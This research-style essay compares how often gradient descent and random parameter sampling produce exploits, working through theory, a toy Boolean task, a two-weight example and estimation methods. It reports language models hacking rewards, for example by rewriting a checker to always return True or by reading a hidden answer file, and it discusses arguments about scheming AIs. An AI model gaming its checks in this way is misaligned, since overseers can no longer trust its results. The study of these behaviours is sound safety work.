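# Does gradient descent find exploits as often as random parameters would?

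## The two frequencies and why exploits are a test of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent trains a network by starting from random parameters, then repeatedly working out which small change would improve the network's score on an objective and making that change. A designer writes the objective, which rarely matches their intention in every detail. A network can therefore score well either through an honest solution, which does the intended task, or through an exploit, which uses a flaw in the objective without doing the task.

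In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model gets an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine some numbers to reach a target. One file holds the puzzle and the model's solution, another holds the code that checks the solution, and the model can edit both. The larger model, trained on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, rewrote the checking function to always return True instead of solving the puzzle. A smaller model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to match an expression it could already write. At their peaks, the larger model cheated in about 96% of attempts and the smaller one in about 60%.

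When an exploit and an honest solution score equally well, something other than the score must determine which one training produces. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, sorts a model's responses into correct ones, hacks that the checker wrongly accepts, and rejected ones. The expected reward is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack, so shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change it.

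One way to test whether gradient descent affects how often exploits appear is to compare two frequencies. The first is the share of exploits among randomly drawn parameters that score well. The second is the share of exploits among many networks trained by gradient descent. If the two differ, gradient descent itself makes exploits more or less likely than their share of the well-scoring parameters would suggest. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published both frequencies for a labelled exploit, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

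### Two ways to count

Both counts depend on the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the parameters and returns the function the network computes with them. The term comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). Many settings give the same function. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

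A "function" here means the network's outputs on a fixed, finite list of inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. This network has 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 possible functions.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define three probabilities on top of this map. The prior probability of a function f is

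$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{M}(\theta) = f]\; P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here θ is a full setting of the parameters, M is the parameter-function map, and P_par is the distribution the parameters are drawn from, usually a bell curve for each one. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The integral therefore adds up the probability of every parameter setting that computes f, which gives the chance that a randomly initialized network computes f before any training.

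Next comes the training set S, a list of inputs x_i with correct labels y_i. Mingard and colleagues use a 0-1 likelihood: P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the correct label on every training input and 0 if it makes even one mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{P(S|f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The denominator P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set. P_B(f|S) is the share of f among random draws that fit the training set.

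The last of the three describes training. In slightly condensed notation it is

$$P_{\text{OPT}}(f|S) = \int q(f \mid \theta_0, S)\; p_0(\theta_0)\, d\theta_0$$

Here θ_0 is the random starting point, drawn from the distribution p_0. The factor q(f | θ_0, S) is the probability that the optimiser OPT, started at θ_0 and trained on S, ends at parameters that compute f. In the main experiments, a run ends after the first full pass through the data that leaves the network labelling every training example correctly, and runs that never get there do not count. To estimate P_OPT, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how many reached each function.

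An exploit is usually a whole class of functions, since many networks can abuse the same flaw while differing in details. One therefore sums over the class. Write X for the exploits that fit the training set and H for the honest solutions that fit it. The denominator P(S) is the same for both and cancels:

$$\frac{P_B(X|S)}{P_B(H|S)} = \frac{\sum_{f \in X} P(f)}{\sum_{f \in H} P(f)}$$

The training data rule out functions that do not fit, but they do not change the odds of exploits to honest solutions among the functions that remain. Suppose that out of every million random draws, three are exploits that fit and one is an honest solution that fits. The odds under random sampling are then 3 to 1, so 75% of the draws that fit are exploits. If 75% of training runs also end in exploits, the two frequencies agree. If 99% do, the odds are 99 to 1, which means gradient descent has multiplied them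 by 33.

All this assumes that both solutions fit perfectly. If the exploit scores higher, the answer depends on the passing score. The ratio stays the same if both solutions pass, but if the passing score is so high that only the exploit reaches it, every passing solution is the exploit.

Mingard and colleagues found that P_B and P_OPT agree closely on small image tasks. The functions that carried most of the probability in those tests were nearly correct labellings that differed on a few images. P_B may or may not predict P_OPT as well for exploits, since an exploit can match an honest solution on all the training data and behave completely differently on other inputs.

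### Three quantities called volume

Researchers often explain such results by saying that some solutions take up more "volume" in parameter space. The word refers to three different quantities, and the differences between them matter for exploits.

One is the prior probability P(f), the total probability of all parameter settings that compute f, whether they form one large region or many small, scattered ones. Mingard and colleagues call this total the "basin volume" of the function.

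The local volume of a trained network is the probability that randomly drawn parameters land in the region around it where its behaviour or its loss (its error score) changes by no more than a set tolerance. To find the edge of that region, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from the trained parameters and move outward in a straight line in every direction until the change exceeds the tolerance. They put the local volume of Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Nobody will find such a network by guessing, so for networks of realistic size, researchers have to estimate the probability instead of counting hits among random draws.

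P_OPT measures the size of the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training ends at a given solution. The network can still perform terribly at a point in the basin. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017) note in *Energy Landscapes for Machine Learning* that checking whether a point belongs to a basin takes a full minimisation from that point. The basin also depends on the training procedure, so a new learning rate can change it without changing P(f).

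A hypothetical example shows how rankings by local volume, total prior probability and basin of attraction can differ. Suppose the honest solution occupies a single region with a prior probability of one in a billion, while the exploit occupies a thousand separate regions, each with a probability of one in a hundred billion. The local volume around a network that has learned the honest solution is then a hundred times that around a network that has learned the exploit, but the exploit's total prior probability is ten times higher. Now suppose that a half-formed version of the honest rule already lowers the loss, while a half-formed exploit does not. Gradient descent may then move towards the honest solution from almost every starting point, giving it the larger basin of attraction despite its lower prior probability.

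The first half of that example has some support in real networks. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured local volumes for a spiral-shaped classification task and for modular arithmetic. In some cases, training ended at solutions with less local volume than others that fit the same data. They suggest that many small solutions of one kind may together take up more volume than a few large ones, but their volume estimates varied a good deal and they consider this idea only partly supported. Their straight-line method misses any part of a region that a straight line from the solution can't reach without leaving the region.

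Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic argument that the sizes of basins of attraction should usually follow the prior. If one function has many orders of magnitude more prior probability than another, we would expect its basin to be larger too. The argument weakens as the differences in prior probability shrink. When the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, which made the posterior less strongly biased, the functions that both methods found held 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under training. The argument could well be similarly weak for an exploit and an honest solution with similar prior probabilities.

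Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, reach a related conclusion from theory. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that it settles locally into a Bayesian posterior adjusted for which regions the optimiser can reach. Scherlis and Belrose also think real training probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They favour the weaker claim that training reaches whole low-loss regions in proportion to their prior probability, even if it reaches some points within a region more often than others. Both views are versions of the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalise mainly because good solutions fill more of parameter space than bad ones.

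### Simplicity bias

What makes one function more probable than another under random parameters? Largely its simplicity. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper limit on how often random inputs to a map can produce a given output, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to neural networks:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

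Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of its shortest description. Kolmogorov complexity is impossible to compute in general, so researchers instead measure how well the list of outputs compresses. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. When a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on P(f). For the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion parameter settings and estimated from the pattern of frequencies that P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical network the bias toward simple functions almost exactly offsets this growth, so random draws spread fairly evenly over levels of complexity.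 When they used tanh units instead and much larger random weights, the bias was too weak to offset the growth.

The bound does not imply that the simpler of the two solutions will be more probable, because it sets a maximum probability for each output but no minimum. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, point out that an output can be both simple and rare, though such outputs have little probability in total. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable, using four maps, none of them a neural network. For pairs produced by random inputs, the prediction was right 78% to 82% of the time. For pairs picked evenly from the list of outputs,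 it was right 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. An exploit and an honest solution that a researcher has chosen by hand are probably more like the evenly picked pairs.

It is also unclear in advance whether the exploit or the honest solution is simpler. A checking function that always returns True is one line of code, however hard the puzzle. Other exploits require the network to find the flaw, recognise when it applies, and perhaps carry out several steps to use it, none of which the honest solution needs.

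In experiments, language models cheat less when the exploit is harder to reach and more when the honest route is harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played the word game Wordle on a computer that had the answer in a file. They cheated less with each step taken to hide the file, from leaving it in plain view to encrypting it in a maze of folders. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most flaws planted in a grader led to a rapid surge in exploitation. The one exception rewarded a rigid text format, which may have been hard for the small model to produce. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that almost never cheated on standard tasks began to do so on harder versions, though the best behaved cheated at rates of only 1% or 2%.

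These models were all pretrained on huge amounts of text, and the studies measured how hard an exploit is to find or carry out, not its probability under random parameters. Still, the results make it implausible that exploits are always the simpler option.

The size of the class also matters. If an exploit takes ten more bits to describe than the honest solution, the bound (with a equal to 1) lowers the upper limit on its probability by a factor of 1,024. But if there are 1,024 versions of the exploit for every version of the honest solution, and all of them have probabilities near their limits, the two classes are about equally likely. A network that has disabled the check can give any answer, so such large classes are easy to imagine.

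### The counting argument

The comparison also bears on a dispute about much larger systems. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether training will produce schemers, models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. According to the counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer could do so with a wide range of long-term goals, so more of the high-scoring models are schemers and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith doubts this strict version because it treats training as a uniform draw from the high-scoring models. He gives more weight to a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming are only a reason to take the possibility seriously. He also notes that a schemer's goal could be simpler, but its extra reasoning would take up parameters.

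Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks will memorise their training data. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples fails on other sums, yet the network generalised. Defenders answer that one should count parameter settings or programs instead of functions, because many more of them implement a simple function than a complex one. They say this count correctly predicts generalisation and still favours misaligned goals. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) objects that any such count depends on how one samples, and that goals are a poor proxy for the things that training samples from.

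In his response to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith observes that counting arguments and simplicity arguments both assume one can ignore the path gradient descent takes. Both arguments use P_B in place of P_OPT. We can check whether this works for exploits on a task small enough to estimate both frequencies.

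## Building a small task with an honest solution and an exploit

To count exploits under both random sampling and training, a researcher needs a task with an honest solution and an exploit that can both be written down in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* similarly requires, for tests of language models, that the designer define the hacks and that a program can determine with certainty whether a model used one. In some of its games, the program flags any read of the file that holds the answer. Comparing training with random sampling also requires random parameters to produce both solutions often enough to count, which is harder to meet and rules out models close to the size of a language model.

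The seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and it is small enough for a computer to quickly list its outputs on all 128 possible inputs. In a hypothetical task for this network, the designer wants it to copy the first bit of the input. The seventh bit is a flag that doesn't affect the correct answer, but the grading program has a bug in how it handles inputs whose flag is 1. In one version of the bug, the program never checks the answers to flagged inputs. In the other, it treats 1 as the correct answer to every flagged input.

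The honest solution outputs the first bit on all 128 inputs. The exploit outputs the first bit when the flag is 0 and outputs 1 when the flag is 1. The two differ only on the 32 inputs where the flag is 1 and the first bit is 0.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a similar setup for a language model with 135 million parameters. Each of its six toy environments combines an intended task, a planted hack and a condition on the input under which the hack is undetectable. That condition works much like the flag.

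### Requirements for the task

The network must be able to compute both functions. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers, can compute "first bit or flag". If the bug instead reversed the correct answers to flagged inputs, the exploit would have to output 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. No perceptron can do this, so the exploit could never appear. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a network with n binary inputs and l hidden layers can compute every Boolean function if each hidden layer has n + 2^(n−1−log₂ l) + 1 units. For seven inputs and two hidden layers, that is 7 + 32 + 1 = 40, the width of the network above.

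Training must also be able to reach the passing score. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, often failed to reach zero error on this network even after many thousands of steps. They switched to a variant that more often picks examples the network has recently got wrong. Failed runs are not counted, so if runs heading for the honest solution get stuck more often than runs heading for the exploit, the remaining runs will overstate how often training leads to exploits.

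The researcher then needs probe inputs, on which the two solutions give different outputs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar idea for reinforcement learning, using the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. A maze is "non-distinguishing" if every ideal way to reach the corner is also an ideal way to reach the cheese. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show which goal the mouse has learned. In the Boolean task, the probe inputs are the 32 on which the solutions differ.

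The designer has to deliberately keep probe inputs out of training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64 in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the paper on simplicity discussed above. They give the average probability that a function with error rate ε makes no mistakes on m random training examples as (1 − ε)^m. The exploit is wrong on a quarter of all inputs, so its chance of fitting 64 random, correctly labelled examples is about one in 100 million.

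Many networks will be neither honest nor exploits. If the grader never checks the 64 flagged inputs, 2^64 functions fit the training data perfectly, one for each way of answering those inputs. Only one of these functions is the honest solution, and only one is the exploit. *SimHack* (2026), a study of language models that write code, sorts programs into hacks, correct solutions and others. In one of its environments, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails every other test. Under a similarly strict rule for the Boolean task, a network would count as an exploit only if it outputs 1 on all 64 flagged inputs, and as honest only if it outputs the first bit on all of them.

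A looser rule, such as allowing two mistakes on the probes, gives the researcher more networks to count, but some of them compute something else. The third category can also contain solutions nobody thought of. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images in which several cues each predicted the label, and some networks apparently used a cue the researchers had not listed.

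An honest solution can also resemble an exploit by accident. In the sorting task from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, the hack is to copy the input list without sorting it. Even a perfect sorter may leave some numbers where they were, because they were already in the right place. The measure of hacking subtracts this overlap, so a perfect sorter scores zero.

Both solutions must turn up often enough in random draws to be counted. For the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of the function ranked r by frequency is about 1/(89r). In ten billion random draws, a function needs a probability of one in 100 million to turn up about 100 times. By this formula, only about the million most common of the 2^128 functions reach that probability. Direct counting therefore works only for very simple exploits, and the results may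 not carry over to more complicated ones.

The two solutions should also be similar in ways unrelated to exploiting a flaw. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that when a random perceptron with no offset has 128 possible inputs, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Few functions output 1 on almost none or almost all of the inputs, so each of those functions is more likely on average. They found a similar bias in networks with hidden layers. In the Boolean task, the honest solution outputs 1 on 64 inputs and the exploit on 96, so this bias may favour the exploit. To check for this, a researcher could add a second task in which the exploit outputs 0 on half of the flagged inputs and 1 on the other half.

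### When both solutions score the same

In the tie case, the grader never checks flagged inputs, so the training set is the 64 inputs whose flag is 0. The honest solution and the exploit both answer all 64 correctly, so the predicted odds are the ratio of their prior probabilities, or prior volumes, as derived above.

Suppose, for illustration, that the honest solution has a prior volume of 10^-3 and the exploit has a prior volume of 10^-6. The formula above would put functions with those volumes at about rank 11 and rank 11,000. Random sampling would then give a thousand honest solutions for every exploit.

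*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that an agent can learn the wrong goal only if that goal correlates with the intended one in training and diverges from it elsewhere. Whether the agent does so then depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. The tie case separates these two influences because the ratio of prior volumes depends only on the model.

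In a tie, the training data don't show which solution the designer wanted. If the designer had wanted "first bit or flag", the data, the random draws and the training runs would all be the same, but the solution now called honest would be the failure. A result from one pair of functions therefore applies only to those two functions. To learn about exploits in general, researchers would need many pairs chosen to resemble real flaws, with the exploit simpler than the honest solution in some pairs and more complicated in others.

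### When the exploit scores higher

Suppose the grader counts 1 as the correct answer to every flagged input. The designer trains on the 64 unflagged inputs and eight of the 32 flagged inputs whose first bit is 0, and keeps the other 24 as probes. The exploit matches the grader's answer on all 72 training inputs, while the honest solution matches it on 64, or 88.9%.

If only a perfect score passes, neither count includes the honest solution, so the comparison can't show whether gradient descent favours exploits.

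One fix is to lower the passing score to 64 out of 72. Both solutions then pass, and the odds return to a thousand to one in favour of the honest solution. But the honest solution fails if the passing score is 65, so the result depends heavily on a somewhat arbitrary choice. A lower passing score also allows many other functions to pass. There are about 13.6 billion ways to answer 72 yes-or-no questions with at most eight mistakes, and most of them match neither solution.

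A lenient passing score can let a bad solution through even when the grader is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a mouse that always heads for the corner can still score within the allowed distance of the best if a small enough share of the training mazes separate the two goals. Their theorem doesn't show how often training finds such a policy.

The other fix is to keep all the random draws and give each a weight of exp(n × score), where n sets how much the score matters. Statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior, and Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a version of it for policies in reinforcement learning. Writing s_X and s_H for the scores of the exploit and the honest solution, the odds become

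$$\frac{P(X)}{P(H)}\; e^{\,n(s_X - s_H)}$$

With prior volumes of 10^-6 for the exploit and 10^-3 for the honest solution, the two are equally likely when n(s_X − s_H) equals ln 1000, or about 6.9. Above that value, the exploit's higher score outweighs the honest solution's larger volume, so the exploit is more likely. In the Boolean task the scores differ by one ninth, so this happens when n exceeds about 62.

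Using that value means placing surprisingly little trust in the grader. At n = 62, each mistake multiplies a function's weight by about 0.42, which is roughly the penalty someone would apply if they thought 30% of the grader's labels were wrong. Someone who expected errors in only 1% of labels would divide the weight by 99 for each mistake. The exploit's eight extra correct answers would then put it ahead by about nine trillion to one, despite its smaller volume. Just two mislabelled examples would overcome the honest solution's thousandfold advantage in volume. When labels are fairly reliable, prior volume can therefore decide between an exploit and an honest solution only if their scores are very close.

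No obvious value of n corresponds to gradient descent. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) treats n as a tuning parameter that controls how widely the posterior spreads, and argues that choosing it takes care. In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), one of the automatic methods tested for choosing n tended to pick values that were too large. If the exploit scores higher, a researcher who adjusts n after seeing the training results can also match any odds that favour the exploit more than the ratio of prior volumes does. A fair test would choose n beforehand using other tasks, or show the predicted odds for a range of values.

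### An exact example with two weights

For a very simple network, one can work out both frequencies exactly. The following example is an illustration computed here and does not come from a published experiment. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, and has two weights:

$$\text{output} = \text{sign}(w_1x_1 + c\,w_2x_2)$$

The constant c sets the scale of the second input. In the training data, the two inputs are always equal and the label is x₁. On the probes, the inputs are opposite. The honest solution follows x₁ and the exploit follows x₂, which might be a leaked copy of the answer that happens to be right throughout training. Flipping the signs of both inputs flips the sign of the output, so one training example, (1, 1), and one probe, (1, −1), are enough.

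The network fits the training data if w₁ + c·w₂ is positive. On the probe, the sum inside the sign function is w₁ − c·w₂, and the network is honest if this sum is positive and an exploit if it is negative. A network that fits is therefore an exploit if c·w₂ is greater than |w₁| and honest otherwise, ignoring exact ties, which have probability zero.

**Random sampling.** Draw both weights from a standard bell curve and plot them as a point, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical one. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The networks that fit make up half of the plane, an angle of π. The exploits make up a wedge around the upper half of the vertical axis, extending arctan(c) to either side. Their share of the networks that fit is therefore

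$$\frac{2\arctan(c)}{\pi}$$

For c = 3, this is 79.5%. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the percentage, because the directions stay the same.

**Gradient flow, stopped at zero error.** Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Half of all random starting points already fit the data, so training stops at once and the share of exploits among them is still 2·arctan(c)/π. From the other half, training has to raise w₁ + c·w₂. The gradient always points in the direction (1, c), so the weights move in a straight line until w₁ + c·w₂ reaches zero. At that point the two inputs contribute equally strongly in opposite directions, and the network is an exploit if w₂ is the positive weight. Movement in the direction (1, c) leaves the position at right angles to it unchanged, and that position is equally likely to be on either side. Half of these runs therefore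 end in exploits. The overall share is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2\arctan(c)}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

For c = 3, this is 64.8%.

The logistic loss on each training example is ln(1 + e^−m), where m = w₁ + c·w₂. It keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so gradient flow never stops. After the weights have moved by s·(1, c), the sum on the probe is w₁ − c·w₂ + s(1 − c²), where w₁ and w₂ are now the starting weights. When c = 3, the last term is −8s, which eventually outweighs any starting point, so the share of exploits rises to 100% as training continues.

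This last result is a case of a general theorem that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. This direction puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the result for gradient flow. Here the maximum-margin direction is (1, c), so the larger the second input, the larger its weight.

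Changing c shows how much the scale of the input matters:

| Scale of the second input | Exploits under random sampling | Gradient flow stopped at zero error | Logistic loss run without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 79.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
| c = 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| c = 1/3 | 20.5% | 35.2% | 0% |

At c = 1, random sampling, stopping at zero error, and training forever all give a share of 50%, but only because the two inputs are interchangeable. Any training method that treated the inputs alike would give the same result, so a researcher who tested only this case would learn nothing about gradient descent. When c is 3 or 1/3, stopping at zero error gives a share closer to 50% than random sampling does, while training forever pushes the share to an extreme.

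The two frequencies can also agree only because of when training stops. On the c = 3 task, the share of exploits is 79.5%, the same as under random sampling, if training stops when the loss falls to about 0.19, but it reaches 99% by a loss of about 0.004. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues also "overtrained" some networks, continuing for a set number of passes through the data after they reached zero error. Measuring the share of exploits at several stopping points would be more informative than measuring it at one.

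The extremes in the last column can take very long to appear. Soudry and colleagues showed that the weights approach their final direction only logarithmically, while the loss falls much faster. With c = 1.1, the share of exploits reaches 99% only when the loss is around 10^-16. Real training would usually stop long before that, at a share much closer to 50%.

Step size and the choice of optimiser also change the results. Suppose again that c = 3 and training stops at zero error, but the steps are very large compared with the starting weights. One step then turns nearly every network that did not fit at the start into an exploit, which raises the overall share of exploits to 89.8%. An optimiser that takes tiny steps but always changes both weights equally, roughly as Adam does at first, gives 57.4%. The random-sampling share is 79.5% in both cases.

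Feature scale also affects which features larger networks rely on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built datasets with two hidden features and separately set how well each predicted the label and its scale, meaning how strongly it appeared in the input. They used a grid of 900 probes to see which feature the networks relied on. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even if that feature was the worse predictor.

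*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links this kind of preference to the speed of learning. In the two-weight network with c = 3, the second weight grows three times as fast as the first, and the network then multiplies it by three. As a result, x₂'s contribution to the output grows nine times as fast as x₁'s.

Hermann and colleagues found little preference for the stronger feature in linear models, although the two-weight network is linear and has a strong one. The difference probably comes from the data. When both features are noisy, one combination usually fits best, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. When the two features always agree, the data don't determine the combination, so it depends on the starting point and the path of training. However, noise alone does not always prevent a preference for the stronger feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut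 Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input predicted the label perfectly, but the model relied on a larger, imperfect one and memorised the exceptions. It classified every training example correctly, but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

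## Estimating how often random parameters give each solution

In the two-weight network, geometry gives the exact share of exploits among random draws. With thousands of weights, researchers have to estimate the share. Counting how many random draws give each solution is the most trustworthy method, but it works only for common solutions. Methods for estimating rarer solutions depend on more assumptions.

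### Guess and Check

A procedure called Guess and Check draws every parameter at random, keeps the network if it answers every training input correctly, and repeats. The fraction of networks kept estimates the probability that a random network fits the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) used this procedure on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 7s. To count exploits, a researcher would also run each kept network on the probe inputs and classify it as an exploit, an honest solution or something else.

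If a solution has probability p, then N random draws of the parameters contain about Np copies of it, and the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). Getting the error down to 10% therefore takes about 100 copies, or 10^8 draws when p = 10^-6. In the tie case described earlier, with assumed prior volumes of 10^-3 for the honest solution and 10^-6 for the exploit, 10^8 draws would contain about 100,000 honest solutions and 100 exploits, so nearly all the uncertainty in the odds would come from the exploit count.

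Even if no draw produces an exploit, the draws still put an upper limit on the exploit's probability. If a solution has probability p, the chance that N draws all miss it is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p is larger than about 3/N, so 3/N is the 95% upper limit. Suppose a billion draws contain 1,000 honest solutions and no exploits. The exploit's probability is then probably below 3 × 10^-9, and the odds of exploit to honest are below about 3 to 1,000. If half of the training runs then ended in exploits and half in honest solutions, gradient descent would have multiplied those odds by more than 300.

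The draws do not depend on the training data, so the same set can be reused for many tasks. For the seven-input network, a researcher could store each draw's answers to all 128 possible inputs and look up any pair of solutions later. Ten billion draws would take about 160 gigabytes.

Most of the computing time goes to drawing random networks until one fits the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that the average number of draws needed is one divided by the probability that a draw fits. As a baseline, Peleg and Hein use a function that guesses at random, which labels all n images in a two-class task correctly with probability 2^-n. That is one in 65,536 for 16 training images and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. They limited their study to two-class tasks with few training images, mostly 32 or fewer.

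A real network with random parameters can be much more or much less likely to fit the training set than this baseline. In the tie case, a random function fits all 64 training inputs with a probability of about 5 × 10^-20. But if the honest solution alone has a prior volume of 10^-3, at least one random network in a thousand fits. However, random networks tend to give the same answer to every input, and those that do cannot fit a training set that contains both classes. Peleg and Hein point out that this can make networks less likely than a random function to fit a very small training set.

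Having more parameters does not in itself make Guess and Check slower to find a fit. When Peleg and Hein widened one network from 269 to 43,746 parameters, the probability of fitting the digit images stayed about the same, but adding layers lowered it. The method fails when the solution is rare, even if the network is small.

### Gaussian processes for wide networks

Guess and Check throws away almost every network it draws. For very wide networks, we can avoid drawing the ones that don't fit. Each output of a random network is a sum of many small contributions, so as the layers get wider, the outputs on any fixed list of inputs approach a joint bell curve. This limit is called a Gaussian process. A table of covariances, which shows how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together, describes it completely. The table depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the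 weights.

Mingard and colleagues used this approximation for their estimates of P_B, the random-sampling posterior. For squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the output and the label, the calculation has an exact solution:

1. Compute the covariances for all the training and test inputs.
2. Condition on the training labels, coded as −1 and 1, with a small allowance for error (a variance of 0.002).
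3. Draw a set of outputs for the test inputs from the resulting bell curve, and turn positive outputs into 1 and the rest into 0.
4. Repeat, typically a million times, and count how often each set of answers appears.

Guess and Check would have no realistic chance of fitting 10,000 training images, but here every sample already fits. To measure exploits, one would use the probes as test inputs and count how often the samples' answers match each solution.

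The squared-loss version requires training outputs to be close to −1 or 1, while Guess and Check accepts any output with the right sign. Mingard and colleagues believe the difference is small. It could matter more if networks that compute the exploit typically fit the training data with larger or smaller outputs than networks that compute the honest solution.

For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they required only each output to have the right sign. The exact formulas don't work under this condition, so they used an approximation called expectation propagation. It replaces each condition of the form "this output is positive" with a bell-shaped factor and adjusts the factors one at a time until they stop changing. This gives a new bell curve to sample from and an estimate of the probability of any given set of labels.

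That estimate gives a probability even for a function far too rare to appear in a sample. Finding the odds between one exploit and one honest solution takes two calculations, one for each prior probability. A looser definition of the exploit takes more work because it includes more functions. Allowing up to two wrong answers on the 64 flagged inputs of the Boolean task adds 2,080 functions, each with its own probability to estimate.

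Expectation propagation tends to underestimate probabilities. In one check, its estimates for all possible labellings of the test images summed to about 0.1, although the true total is 1. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for a network that classified digits, 97 for one that classified radar signals, and 115,000 for one that classified film reviews.

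The researchers found that expectation propagation estimates relative probabilities better than absolute ones. Its error cancels in the ratio of the exploit's probability to the honest solution's only if it scales both by the same factor, which is not always the case. To check the estimates, they drew ten billion random parameter settings for the seven-input network and kept those that fit 32 of the 128 inputs. Expectation propagation came close to these direct counts when the target function was very simple, but its values were much too low when the target was more complex. For the most complex targets, sampling from the approximation never produced the same function more than once. If the exploit is the more complex solution, this error would make it look rarer than it is. The squared-loss method agreed reasonably well with the direct counts, so it is the safer choice when both solutions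 are common enough to sample.

Peleg and Hein object that the approach assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used layers of 1,024 units to stay close to that limit, and cited earlier evidence that the approximation describes random networks of finite width well. A researcher could test the approximation on the exploit task by comparing it with Guess and Check on a network small enough to use both methods.

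### Wang-Landau sampling

*Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common each level of training error is among all possible networks. It uses the Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists use to count a material's possible states at each energy level, where some levels have vastly more states than others. A simpler method would be to change weights at random, accept every change, and record how long this random walk spends at each level of error. Over a very long walk, the time at each level would match its share of all networks, but the walk would almost never reach the rare levels. The Wang-Landau algorithm pushes the walk towards rare levels and calculates how common each level is from how much pushing was needed.

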